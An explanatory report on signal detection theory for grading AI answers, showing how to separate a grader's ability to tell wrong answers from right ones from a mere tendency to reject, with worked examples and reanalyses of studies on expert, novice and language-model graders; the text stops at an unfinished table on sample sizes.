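# Do experts spot wrong AI answers better, or do they only reject more? Discrimination and acceptance threshold in grading

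## The two quantities behind an accept-or-reject verdict

People who build or use AI systems often have no answer key to tell them which answers are right, so they rely on graders, who may be people or other AI models, to read each answer and accept or reject it. The verdicts are used to score a system, filter the answers that users see, or reward a model during training. Expert graders are expensive, and people usually hire them to catch mistakes that others miss.

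Suppose a study finds that experts rejected 84% of the wrong AI answers they read, and novices rejected 50%. These figures fit two explanations equally well. The experts may have been better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or they may only have rejected more answers of every kind, including correct ones. Someone who rejected 84% of answers at random, without reading them, would also reject 84% of the wrong ones on average.

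Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Accuracy* about AI models that check other models' work, writing that a judge that rejects more "may simply be more suspicious". They add that the two cases call for opposite remedies. A grader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs to be replaced by a more capable one, while a grader who is too suspicious needs only a different standard for rejecting.

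Signal detection theory, a method from psychology and statistics, distinguishes between the two accounts. It requires knowing how often each group rejected correct answers, which the comparison above leaves out.

### Four outcomes and two rates

An answer is either wrong or correct, and the grader either rejects or accepts it, so there are four possible outcomes. The terms in brackets are psychologists' names for these outcomes when the "signal" to be detected is a wrong answer.

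| | Grader rejects | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | catch (hit) | missed error (miss) |
| **Answer is correct** | false rejection (false alarm) | correct acceptance (correct rejection) |

The term in the last cell, "correct rejection", is easy to misread. In the laboratory, it means that an observer said "no signal" when there was none. Here, it means that a grader *accepted* a correct answer.

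The table has four cells but only two independent numbers, because the shares in each row add up to one. A study needs to report both numbers to describe the grader's verdicts fully. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, and the false rejection rate, F, is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects.

### From impression to verdict

The theory assumes that a grader cannot directly see whether an answer is correct. The grader instead forms an impression of how wrong the answer looks, on a continuous scale. This impression varies partly because some wrong answers are fluent and plausible, while some correct ones look odd. It also varies because the same grader may notice an error one day and miss it on another.

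In the standard version of the model, a grader's impressions of the correct answers form a bell curve (a normal distribution). The impressions of the wrong answers form a second bell curve of the same width, further toward the "looks wrong" end. The curves overlap because some correct answers look worse than some wrong ones.

A verdict has only two values, so the grader needs a cut-off and rejects any answer whose impression falls beyond it. H is the area under the wrong-answer curve beyond the cut-off, and F is the corresponding area under the correct-answer curve. The tutorial *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* presents all four outcomes this way, as areas under two normal curves. If the curves don't move, shifting the cut-off changes both H and F in the same direction, so a grader who catches more errors by becoming stricter must also reject more correct answers.

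The function z converts areas back to distances. The value z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (center 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the curve's area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is 0.99, and z(0.16) is −0.99.

Now measure impressions in standard deviations and put the center of the correct-answer curve at 0. Call the center of the wrong-answer curve d' and the position of the cut-off k. A share F of the correct answers lies beyond k, which means that k = −z(F). A share H of the wrong answers lies beyond k as well, which means that the cut-off sits z(H) below the center of their curve: d' − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives

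d' = z(H) − z(F).

The grader's **discrimination** (d') is the distance between the two curves. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Discrimination depends on the answers as well as the grader, because subtler errors reduce the distance between the curves for everyone. Comparing experts with novices therefore requires both groups to grade the same answers, or answers of equal difficulty.

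The other quantity is the grader's **acceptance threshold**, how good an answer must look before the grader accepts it. The usual measure is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, k − d'/2. Substituting the expressions above gives

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means the grader is skeptical and rejects answers that seem even slightly wrong, while a positive c means the grader is lenient. At c = 0, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts equals the share of correct answers they reject. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it is not always c = 0.

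A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z, and graders who see only a few wrong answers often produce such rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, uses the common log-linear correction. It adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of wrong answers, and does the same for false rejections and right answers. Ten catches out of ten become 10.5/11, or 0.95, and fifty out of fifty become 0.99, so the d' of a perfect record depends partly on the length of the test.

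### The curve of possible records

For a fixed d', varying the cut-off produces pairs of F and H that form the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. A grader with a d' of 0.99 who falsely rejects 5% of correct answers catches 26% of wrong ones. At a false rejection rate of 16%, the same grader catches 50% of wrong answers, at 31% it is 69%, and at 50% it is 84%. Changing the threshold only moves a grader along this curve, and reaching a higher curve requires better discrimination.

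The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up discrimination without reference to any particular cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more wrong to the grader than a randomly chosen correct answer does, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Under the equal-width model it carries the same information as d':

d' = √2 × z(AUC).

*Represented but misread* (2026) examines how language models judge whether a text is AI-written. A model may give the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every text, yet how strongly it prefers one answer over the other can still rank the texts. The study computes AUC from that preference and d' from AUC, so its measure of discrimination does not depend on where the model's threshold lies.

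AUC is also the safer measure when the two curves differ in width, as they often do in real data. A d' calculated from a single pair of rates then changes with the threshold, and one pair is not enough to detect this.

A simpler summary is Youden's J, the rate of accepting correct answers (H) minus the rate of accepting wrong ones (F). It is zero for a grader who accepts both at the same rate. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, though C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. Calculating J doesn't require assuming bell curves, but its value depends on the threshold. At the four points just listed, which all have a d' of 0.99, J is 0.21, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.34.

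### Three graders

In the opening comparison, the catch rate was 84% for experts and 50% for novices. Here are one novice and two different experts with those rates.

| Grader | H | F | d' | c | AUC | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.99 | +0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Expert A | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Expert B | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

In a hypothetical test, a novice and two experts each grade 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. The novice rejects 50 of the wrong answers and 16 of the correct ones. Expert A rejects 84 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, 34 more of each than the novice. Expert B also rejects 84 wrong answers but, like the novice, rejects 16 correct ones.

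Expert A is no better than the novice at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The curves for correct and wrong answers are as far apart for A as for the novice, and moving the novice's cut-off one standard deviation toward skepticism would reproduce A's record exactly. Both give 134 right verdicts out of 200 on this evenly mixed set, though their accuracy would differ if the share of correct answers changed. Expert B gives 168 right verdicts. If B rejected half of the correct answers, as A does, B would catch about 98% of the wrong ones.

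Catch rate alone does not distinguish grader A from grader B. Peh and colleagues apply this point to the design of checking tests: "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." Their checking tasks include surprising but true statements alongside the errors, and a candidate has to correct the false statements and leave the true ones unchanged.

In this example, A differs from the novice only in threshold, but real experts can differ in both threshold and discrimination. If the experts' false rejection rate had been 0.31, their d' would have been 1.49 and their c −0.25, meaning that they discriminated better than the novice and were also more skeptical. So the useful question about a group of experts is how much of their higher catch rate comes from better discrimination and how much from greater skepticism.

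Thresholds are harder to compare when discrimination differs. The novice and Expert B both reject 16% of correct answers, because their cut-offs lie equally far from the center of the correct-answer curve. Yet c is +0.50 for the novice and 0 for B, which makes B look stricter. B's c is lower only because wrong answers look worse to B, which shifts the midpoint between the two curves toward the wrong answers. Whether B's threshold differs from the novice's therefore depends on the point from which it is measured. This ambiguity does not arise when comparing the novice with A.

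Chen and colleagues measured a case that resembles the step from the novice to Expert A. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with several criteria. Every recommendation either met all the criteria or failed exactly one, and the models were always shown a customer review that revealed any failure. The researchers varied the "trace", a written account of the steps the recommending assistant had supposedly taken to check its work, and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described.

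Without those labels, a detailed trace raised the false rejection rate from 39% to 60%, while the catch rate stayed at 99% or above. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but discrimination (d') rose from 2.42 to 2.66, so someone who saw only the accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the models had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The threshold (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.59, and Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss of accuracy to that shift.

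The rise in false rejections is well supported. The evidence that discrimination held steady is weaker than it seems, because the catch rates are so close to the ceiling. Given the study's design, each catch rate is based on about 285 verdicts on flawed recommendations. The models missed about four errors when shown no trace and none when shown the detailed trace. If they had missed a single error in the detailed condition, d' would have been about 2.3 instead of 2.66, by this report's calculation. That would still be a small change compared with the rise in false rejections, but harder errors would have given a firmer test.

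### From psychophysics to the oversight of AI

The idea that a judgment is a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 published his work on how people perceive physical quantities such as weight. When two weights differ only slightly, the lighter one sometimes feels heavier. Fechner used the frequency of such errors to estimate how far apart the two sensations are on average. Statisticians and psychologists built the modern theory on this in the early 1950s, and the classic account is David Green and John Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In the 1970s and 1980s, medical researchers began using ROC curves to assess diagnostic tests, a problem much like grading.

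Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for such oversight in high-risk settings, and the three argue that it can work only if overseers reliably detect errors. They divide this task into sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, and response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for one. These are the textbook names for discrimination and the acceptance threshold. The paper also gives examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either one.

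Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones. To compute H and F, somebody must first sort the outputs into wrong and correct. This is straightforward for a misclassified image, but they point out that judging a decision unfair requires choosing a standard of fairness first. An overseer who applied a different standard without error would then look like a poor discriminator. The same would happen to an expert who grades essays or medical advice against a key that other experts dispute.

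Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, built the proposal into a broader framework for oversight. They describe overseers as gathering cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. They ask whether the right cues are available and whether the overseer can notice them and interprets them correctly. Missing or unnoticed cues would lower d', whatever the overseer's attitude. They also list, under interpretation, the downsides an overseer expects from errors and from interventions, which relate more naturally to the threshold.

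### Which answer counts as the signal

The formulas above treat a wrong answer as the signal, as do Chen et al. and Peh et al. Many other papers treat a correct answer as the signal, so a reader who moves between the two conventions can easily get the direction of a result backwards.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies people who receive a recommendation from an AI and decide whether to follow it, and cites Langer's work as its model. But its hit rate is the rate of following *correct* advice, which is 1 − F in the terms used here, and its false-alarm rate is the rate of following incorrect advice, which is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), this swap leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Expert A, who has a c of −0.50 in the table above, would have a c of +0.50 under that paper's definitions.

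The meanings of "liberal" and "conservative" also depend on whether the signal is a wrong answer or a correct one. By convention, a liberal observer reports the signal readily and a conservative one reluctantly. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a perception study that uses the standard formulas, a positive c means a bias toward answering "no". A liberal grader therefore rejects a lot if the signal is a wrong answer, but accepts a lot if it is a correct one. "Skeptical" and "lenient" keep their meaning under both conventions. The quickest way to tell which convention a new paper uses is to check which verdict counts as a hit.

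Berger and colleagues studied cases where a person's first judgment disagreed with the AI's, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions in fields from skin cancer to deepfakes. On average, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues call such people conservative advice-takers. If wrong advice is the signal, H is 0.80 (wrong advice rejected) and F is 0.66 (correct advice rejected). These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63 (calculated for this report).

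These people caught 80% of the bad advice because they rejected most advice, good or bad. They were barely better than chance at telling the two apart. The figures come only from cases in which they had already reached the opposite conclusion to the advice, where reluctance to switch is expected, so they do not describe how the same people would grade an answer before forming a view of their own.

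## How grading studies mix the two up, and what separates them

Calculating d' and c requires knowing how often graders reject wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. Some studies measure only one of these rates. Others measure both but average them together, which hides whether experts discriminate better or only reject more. These faults can make experts who only reject more answers seem better at spotting wrong ones, and some of these faults can also make experts who do spot wrong answers better seem only to reject more.

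### Leaving out the correct answers

A study that shows graders only wrong answers can measure only their catch rate. Later analysis can't determine how often they reject correct answers, because they never saw any. If a study includes both kinds of answer but reports only the catch rate, readers can't determine this either, although the researchers could still publish the figure.

The missing number can change the conclusion. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard vocabulary. They made a false version of each by deleting a phrase that the meaning depended on or by swapping key words for related ones, then asked language models whether each definition was correct. They expected the models to accept nearly all the true definitions and miss many false ones,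 but found the opposite. The H and F columns below come from their results; d', c and J were calculated for this report.

| Model | H | F | d' | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.962 | 0.837 | 0.79 | −1.38 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.961 | 0.668 | 1.33 | −1.10 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.622 | 1.28 | −0.95 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.921 | 0.778 | 0.65 | −1.09 | 0.14 |
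| GPT-5 Nano | 0.896 | 0.671 | 0.82 | −0.85 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.99 | +0.16 | 0.38 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught 96.2% of the false definitions, more than any other model, but it also rejected 83.7% of the true ones. Its d' was 0.79, lower than the novice's in the three-grader example. Ejaz and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "systematic rejection bias" rather than genuine discrimination. The threshold is extreme, but a d' above zero means the verdicts still carried some information about which definitions were false.

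A catch rate can hide a real gain too. Turning on reasoning left GPT-5.2's catch rate where it was, at 96.1%, and cut its false rejections from 83.7% to 66.8%. Anyone who looked only at the false definitions would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. (Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the pattern is of more interest than the ranking.)

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 96.2% of the AI portraits, the same catch rate GPT-5.2 had on the definitions, but it also mistook 68.2% of the real photographs for AI images. Its d' was therefore about 1.30, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.2. Claude Fable 5 recognized every AI portrait in the same test and mistook only 22.7% of the photographs for AI images.

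Grading studies can separate discrimination from acceptance threshold by mixing correct answers in with the wrong ones and reporting how often graders reject each kind. Under Peh and colleagues' marking scheme, a candidate who catches the errors but also changes correct content cannot pass.

### Comparing accuracy on an unbalanced set

Plain accuracy does use both kinds of answer, but it weights them by how common they are. If p is the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, then

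accuracy = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)H.

Here are the three graders again, with the same H and F but different base rates. The last row shows a grader who accepts every answer without reading it.

| Grader | 90% of answers correct | 50% correct | 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 81% | 67% | 53% |
| Expert A | 53% | 67% | 81% |
| Expert B | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Accepts everything | 90% | 50% | 10% |

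The novice and Expert A discriminate equally well, but the novice scores 27 points higher on the first set and 27 points lower on the last. On the first set, even Expert B, the best of the three, scores lower than the grader who reads nothing. Researchers also get unbalanced sets by default when they sample a good model's output. A skeptical expert whose habits never changed would seem to get less accurate as the models improved.

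*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from safety testing in which judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, only 8.3% of which contained one. Judge A found 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B found 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks graders in the same order as J.

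Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the base rate but not that of the threshold. From the published counts, A's d' is about 1.76 and B's is about 1.60, a small difference. If both judges had used a neutral threshold, their J would have been about 0.62 and 0.58. Most of A's advantage in J therefore comes from B's greater leniency, and a user who could adjust B's threshold would have little reason to replace B.

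Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, also depends on the base rate, as Collot and colleagues point out. Expert B's kappa against the answer key would be 0.68 if half the answers were correct and 0.43 if 90% were.

### Averaging quality ratings

Many studies use ratings, for instance from 1 to 7, instead of verdicts. If experts give AI answers lower average ratings than novices do, they may have noticed more faults, or they may grade more strictly. To tell which, it is necessary to separate the ratings of correct answers from those of wrong ones, but comparing the two averages is not enough.

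A rating scale from 1 to m has m − 1 boundaries, and each boundary acts as a cut-off. The average rating equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of answers above each boundary. At each boundary, J is the share of correct answers above it minus the share of wrong answers above it, so the gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers is the sum of the J values. Because J changes with the threshold, the gap does too.

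A hypothetical grader with a d' of 1 uses a five-point scale with boundaries at c = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, giving correct answers an average of 3.48 and wrong ones 2.52. If the grader becomes stricter and raises every boundary by one standard deviation, the averages fall to 2.52 and 1.68, although discrimination is unchanged. Reporting only the wrong answers would make their 0.84-point drop look like better detection, while reporting the gap between correct and wrong answers, which shrinks from 0.95 to 0.84, would make the same change look like a loss of discernment.

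Research on misinformation had this problem on a large scale. Bad News is a browser game in which players practice the tricks used to spread false stories, so that they might recognize those tricks later. In early studies, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as evidence that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them reanalyzed the available data with ROC curves. In all but two cases, players had become more skeptical of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. Some experiments published since then did find gains in discrimination, mostly small ones.

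One of the two exceptions was the first study, with about 14,000 players. Its true headlines had been so widely reported that players rated them near the top of the scale before playing, so a change in discrimination could not be measured soundly. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a related problem. If the false items look true at the start and the true items already look doubtful, a general rise in skepticism could be mistaken for better discrimination.

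Researchers can avoid this by treating the ratings as a set of cut-offs and calculating the area under the ROC curve from them.

### Errors in the answer key

H and F are accurate only if the answers were sorted correctly. If an answer on the "correct" list contains a real error, a grader who finds the error and rejects the answer is marked as making a false rejection.

Errors in the answer key lower the best graders' measured discrimination most. Suppose that 10% of the answers marked correct in the key contain a subtle error that its writers missed. Novices don't see these errors either, so their F stays at 0.16. Expert B catches 84% of them, as with other errors, which raises B's measured F to 0.23. B's d' then falls from 1.99 to 1.74 and c moves from 0 to −0.12, so B appears to discriminate less well and to be more inclined to reject because B caught errors that the key's writers missed.

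Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, checked how often this happened in their own data. They took questions with source passages and had a language model alter one fact throughout the passages, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%. Three models answered the questions from the altered passages, then judged every answer against the original passages without knowing what had changed. The judges had to flag *any* factual error, but the answer key recorded only whether an answer had repeated the altered fact.

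In 209 verdicts, a judge flagged an answer that the key marked as free of the planted error. A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different real error, in two the key was wrong about the planted error, and one case was unclear. One answer avoided the planted claim about the US securities regulator but credited that regulator with a lease-accounting rule that the source attributed to another body.

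None of the 25 false alarms reviewed was genuine, so the usual statistical upper bound on the genuine share is about 12%. If that bound held for all 209 false alarms, the judges' pooled F would fall from 19% to about 3%, and their d' would rise from 1.8 to about 3 (calculated here from the published counts). But the audit doesn't justify applying the bound to all 209, because one person reviewed the cases, and Selvam and Ghosh chose them to find out why the false alarms arose, not how common genuine ones were.

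An answer key can also mark an acceptable answer as wrong. Of the 69 false definitions that every model in the terminology study accepted, 62 were only missing a phrase. One defined a "conversational" system as one whose "interaction resembles a human dialog", but left out that the interaction is between user and system. In 62% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong acceptances, the explanation mentioned the flaw but excused it. The model's low catch rate may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as wrong.

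To separate better discrimination from a greater tendency to reject, studies need to ask graders for their reasons and have specialists review the disputed verdicts without knowing who gave them. The specialists should also review a sample of the undisputed verdicts, because reviewing only the rejections counted as false can raise the graders' scores but never lower them. Asking for reasons also reveals when a grader rejected a wrong answer because of a fault it didn't have. In a sample of correct rejections by GPT-5.2 run without reasoning, 12% were based on a fault that was not the real one.

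### Different answers, different warnings

Experts and novices often work in different places, and researchers sometimes give them different material. The terminology study shows how much the material can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2% of the definitions with swapped words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase. Combined with its overall false rejection rate, these figures give a d' of 1.62 for swapped words and 0.62 for missing phrases. If experts had graded the first kind and novices the second, the definitions alone could have produced the whole difference between Expert B and the novice.

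The second exception in the Bad News research seems to be an example of this. In a study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved moderately after the game (by 0.45 standard deviations). But everyone saw the two sets of headlines in the same order, one before playing and one after, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same headlines and 150 Indian participants, but reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not change, and the data were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had one. Their sample was too small to rule out a very small effect, and each test contained only two true headlines.

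Swapping the sets in this way, called counterbalancing, can also support a result. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often. The study counterbalanced the image sets used before and after training. The analysts' d' rose by 0.36, while their threshold moved toward "AI" by only 0.12, which is within the range of chance.

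Selvam and Ghosh had every judge grade every answer, which is even better when the budget allows it. All the judges found the answers from one of the three models harder to grade, but pairing their verdicts on each answer kept this from distorting the comparison between judges.

Instructions matter as much as the answers. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the threshold that pays best. A grader should reject an answer when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one, where

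β = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [stakes on a correct answer / stakes on a wrong one].

The stakes are the benefit of a right verdict plus the harm of a mistaken one. In the equal-width model, the best threshold is c = ln β / d'. With equal stakes and the novice's d' of 0.99, a grader who expects 20% of the answers to be wrong should set c at about +1.4, and one who expects 80% should set it at about −1.4. The novice's and Expert A's thresholds are only 1.0 apart, so a difference in what the two groups were told could more than account for the gap, even if real graders adjust their thresholds much less than is optimal.

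*Represented but misread* checked its method by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, which should shift the acceptance threshold (c) without changing discrimination (d'). When comparing experts with novices, it is safer to give both groups the same information and ask each grader how many errors they expected. Experts may still bring a suspicion of AI from their work that no instruction will remove.

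### Testing a trait on each kind of answer

Once a study has verdicts on both kinds of answer, a regression can separate the two quantities directly. Let W be +½ for a wrong answer and −½ for a correct one, and let E be 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice. Then fit

P(reject) = Φ(b₀ + b₁W + b₂E + b₃WE),

where Φ is the area under the bell curve, the inverse of z. This is a probit regression. For novices, b₀ is −c and b₁ is d'. The coefficient b₂ shows how much more skeptical the experts are, and b₃, the interaction, shows how much better they discriminate. Between the novice and Expert A, b₂ is 0.99 and b₃ is 0. Between the novice and Expert B, b₂ is 0.50 and b₃ is 0.99.

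The meaning of b₂ depends on how W is coded. If W is 0 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, b₃ stays the same, but b₂ becomes the difference in z(F) alone. That difference is zero for Expert B, who rejects correct answers as often as the novice does. A paper that reports "no difference in threshold" should therefore state how it coded the answers.

Psychologists use this model routinely. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* compares how well students with and without dyslexia could tell whether a word was spelled correctly. It interprets the effect of group as a difference in criteria, and the interaction between group and correctness as a difference in discrimination. The analysis of recognition memory in *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion* extends the idea to any personal trait that might affect criteria or discrimination.

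A simpler version needs only two accuracy figures. The formulas for d' and c rearrange to

z(accuracy on wrong answers) = d'/2 − c,

z(accuracy on correct answers) = d'/2 + c.

A trait that only moves the threshold therefore raises accuracy on one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and lowers it equally on the other, while a trait that only improves discrimination raises accuracy on both. The sum of a trait's effects on the two kinds of answer is its effect on discrimination (d'), and half their difference is its effect on the threshold (c).

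In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, and people were free to check them elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right (a coefficient of +0.54) and worse when it was wrong (−0.37). When all the answers were analyzed in one model, the coefficient was 0.06 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that trust doesn't matter.

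The test needs trust's effect on how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, but −0.37 is its effect on accuracy. Accuracy understates rejection because people could reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong option. Yazan and colleagues also modeled agreement with the chatbot, and found that trust raised acceptance of wrong answers by 0.71. If correct decisions to accept or reject count as positive, trust's effect is +0.54 on right answers and −0.71 on wrong ones. The sum is close to zero and the difference is large, as expected if trust mainly makes people lenient. The sizes are only roughly comparable because the coefficients come from separate logistic models. People also rated their trust after the task, when the chatbot's performance could already have affected it.

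Like trust, familiarity with the topic was associated with better performance when the chatbot was right (+0.35) and worse performance when it was wrong (−0.45). This counts slightly against the idea that knowing a subject protects people from bad advice, but people rated their own familiarity, and familiarity is far from expertise. People with more chatbot literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong (+0.41), with no clear effect when it was right. But they were not clearly less likely to agree with its wrong answers, so they may have done better because they were more likely to find the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's.

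Consulting another AI source had a positive coefficient on both kinds of answer, +0.53 and +0.11. Two positive coefficients are what better discrimination would produce, but only the first was statistically significant. An effect that is significant on one kind of answer and not on the other is weak evidence for either explanation. Separating discrimination from threshold requires estimating the sum and the difference of the two coefficients, each with its own margin of error.

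### Few verdicts per grader

Experts are expensive, so each one often grades only a handful of answers. A grader with a true catch rate of 0.84 who sees five wrong answers will catch all five 42% of the time. The log-linear correction described earlier keeps d' finite in such cases but also limits how high it can go. With three wrong and three correct answers, as in the chatbot experiment, the highest possible d' is 2.30, for a perfect record.

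The correction can even make a grader look lenient when their grades show no leniency. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes on three wrong answers and 30 correct ones. The corrected rates are 3.5/4 and 0.5/31, which give a c of +0.50, the same as the novice's, only because the set contained few wrong answers.

Pooling everyone's verdicts before calculating the rates avoids infinite values of d', but it makes graders who differ in strictness look worse at discriminating than they are. If a group has equal numbers of graders like the novice and graders like Expert A, all with a d' of 0.99, the pooled rates are 0.67 and 0.33, which give a d' of 0.88.

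Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, deal with both problems. They take the probit regression above, give each grader a personal threshold and d', and assume that these vary around the group's averages. A grader with six verdicts gets estimates close to those averages, while a grader with 200 gets estimates close to their own data. The same model can include a term for each answer, since some errors are harder for everyone. Without that term, a result may hold only for the particular errors the researchers chose. *Pupil Fluctuations Signal Intentional Forgetting of Natural Scenes* used a multilevel probit model in its analysis of memory for scenes to account for differences between people and between items at once.

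### Whole curves instead of single points

A plain verdict puts each grader at one point on the ROC curve. Asking how confident the grader is provides several points for almost no extra work. Suppose a grader sorts 100 wrong and 100 correct answers into four groups:

| Rating | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 26 | 5 |
| Probably wrong | 24 | 11 |
| Probably right | 19 | 15 |
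| Certainly right | 31 | 69 |

Counting only "certainly wrong" as a rejection gives H = 0.26 and F = 0.05. Adding "probably wrong" gives 0.50 and 0.16, and adding "probably right" gives 0.69 and 0.31. These are three of the points listed earlier for a d' of 0.99. Joining them with straight lines gives an area of 0.72, a little below the true 0.76, because the straight lines run below the curve. A scale with more levels reduces this gap.

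ROC curves overturned a long-standing result about reasoning. People accept an argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable, and many researchers had concluded that believability also changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes how a later team collected confidence ratings and plotted the ROC curves. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on a single curve, so believability had moved only the threshold. Earlier researchers had compared H − F, which is J, and mistaken the threshold shift for a change in discrimination.

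Calculating d' from a single point would not always have prevented such a mistake, because that d' shifts with the threshold when the two bell curves differ in width. In grading they may well differ, since wrong answers range from absurd to nearly right. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) works through an example from visual detection in which the signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the other. In grading terms, a grader who rejects 63% of wrong answers and 16% of correct ones has a d' of 1.33. If the same grader becomes more skeptical and rejects 95% of wrong answers and 84% of correct ones, d' falls to 0.67 even though discrimination has stayed the same.

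The better measure for this case is

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2],

where μ is the distance between the centers of the curves and σ is the width of the wrong-answer curve, both in units of the correct-answer curve's width. With μ and σ both at 1.5, d_a is 1.18 at every threshold. Estimating σ takes at least two points on the curve. Miyoshi and colleagues show that response times can supply the extra points when nobody has collected confidence ratings, because faster responses tend to reflect stronger evidence. In 11 sets of visual data, the two methods gave an average d_a of 1.36 and 1.43, while ordinary d' averaged 1.85. Response times may work less well for long AI answers, where much of the time goes into reading.

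If graders' impressions of correct answers vary more than their impressions of wrong ones, the distortion reverses, and skeptical graders look like better discriminators than they are. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small language models' probabilities for their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities for right answers had the wider spread in all 42 conditions. Those models were rating their own work, so the pattern may not hold for human experts grading an AI, but if it did, it would make skeptical experts look better at discriminating than they are. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* reports that memory researchers have made substantial errors by relying on a single-point d'.

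The terminology study gives only one pair of rates per model, so its rankings are open to this doubt. GPT-5.2 with reasoning ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 by d' (1.33 versus 0.99) but below it by J. The two models have very different thresholds, and their pairs of rates would fall on a single ROC curve if impressions of the true definitions varied 1.3 times as much as impressions of the false ones. The data therefore can't establish which model discriminates better, or whether they differ at all.

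Other comparisons need no assumption about widths. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 caught practically the same share of false definitions as without it but rejected far fewer true ones. A change in threshold alone can't produce that difference, because it only moves a grader along one curve. Nor can it explain the difference between Expert B and the novice, who have equal false rejection rates but very different catch rates.

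### How many answers it takes

Experts A and B have the same catch rate, so they differ only in how they grade correct answers. A rejects 50% of them and B rejects 16%. A test that compares only these two rejection rates needs about 27 correct answers per grader to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Comparing their d' takes more answers, because the catch rates add their own uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n answers, the variance of z(p) is roughly p(1 − p)/(nφ²), where φ is the height of the bell curve at z(p). The standard error of the difference in d' is the square root of the sum of the four variances, two for each expert. The true difference is 0.99, and it must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have the same four-in-five chance of being detected.

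| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
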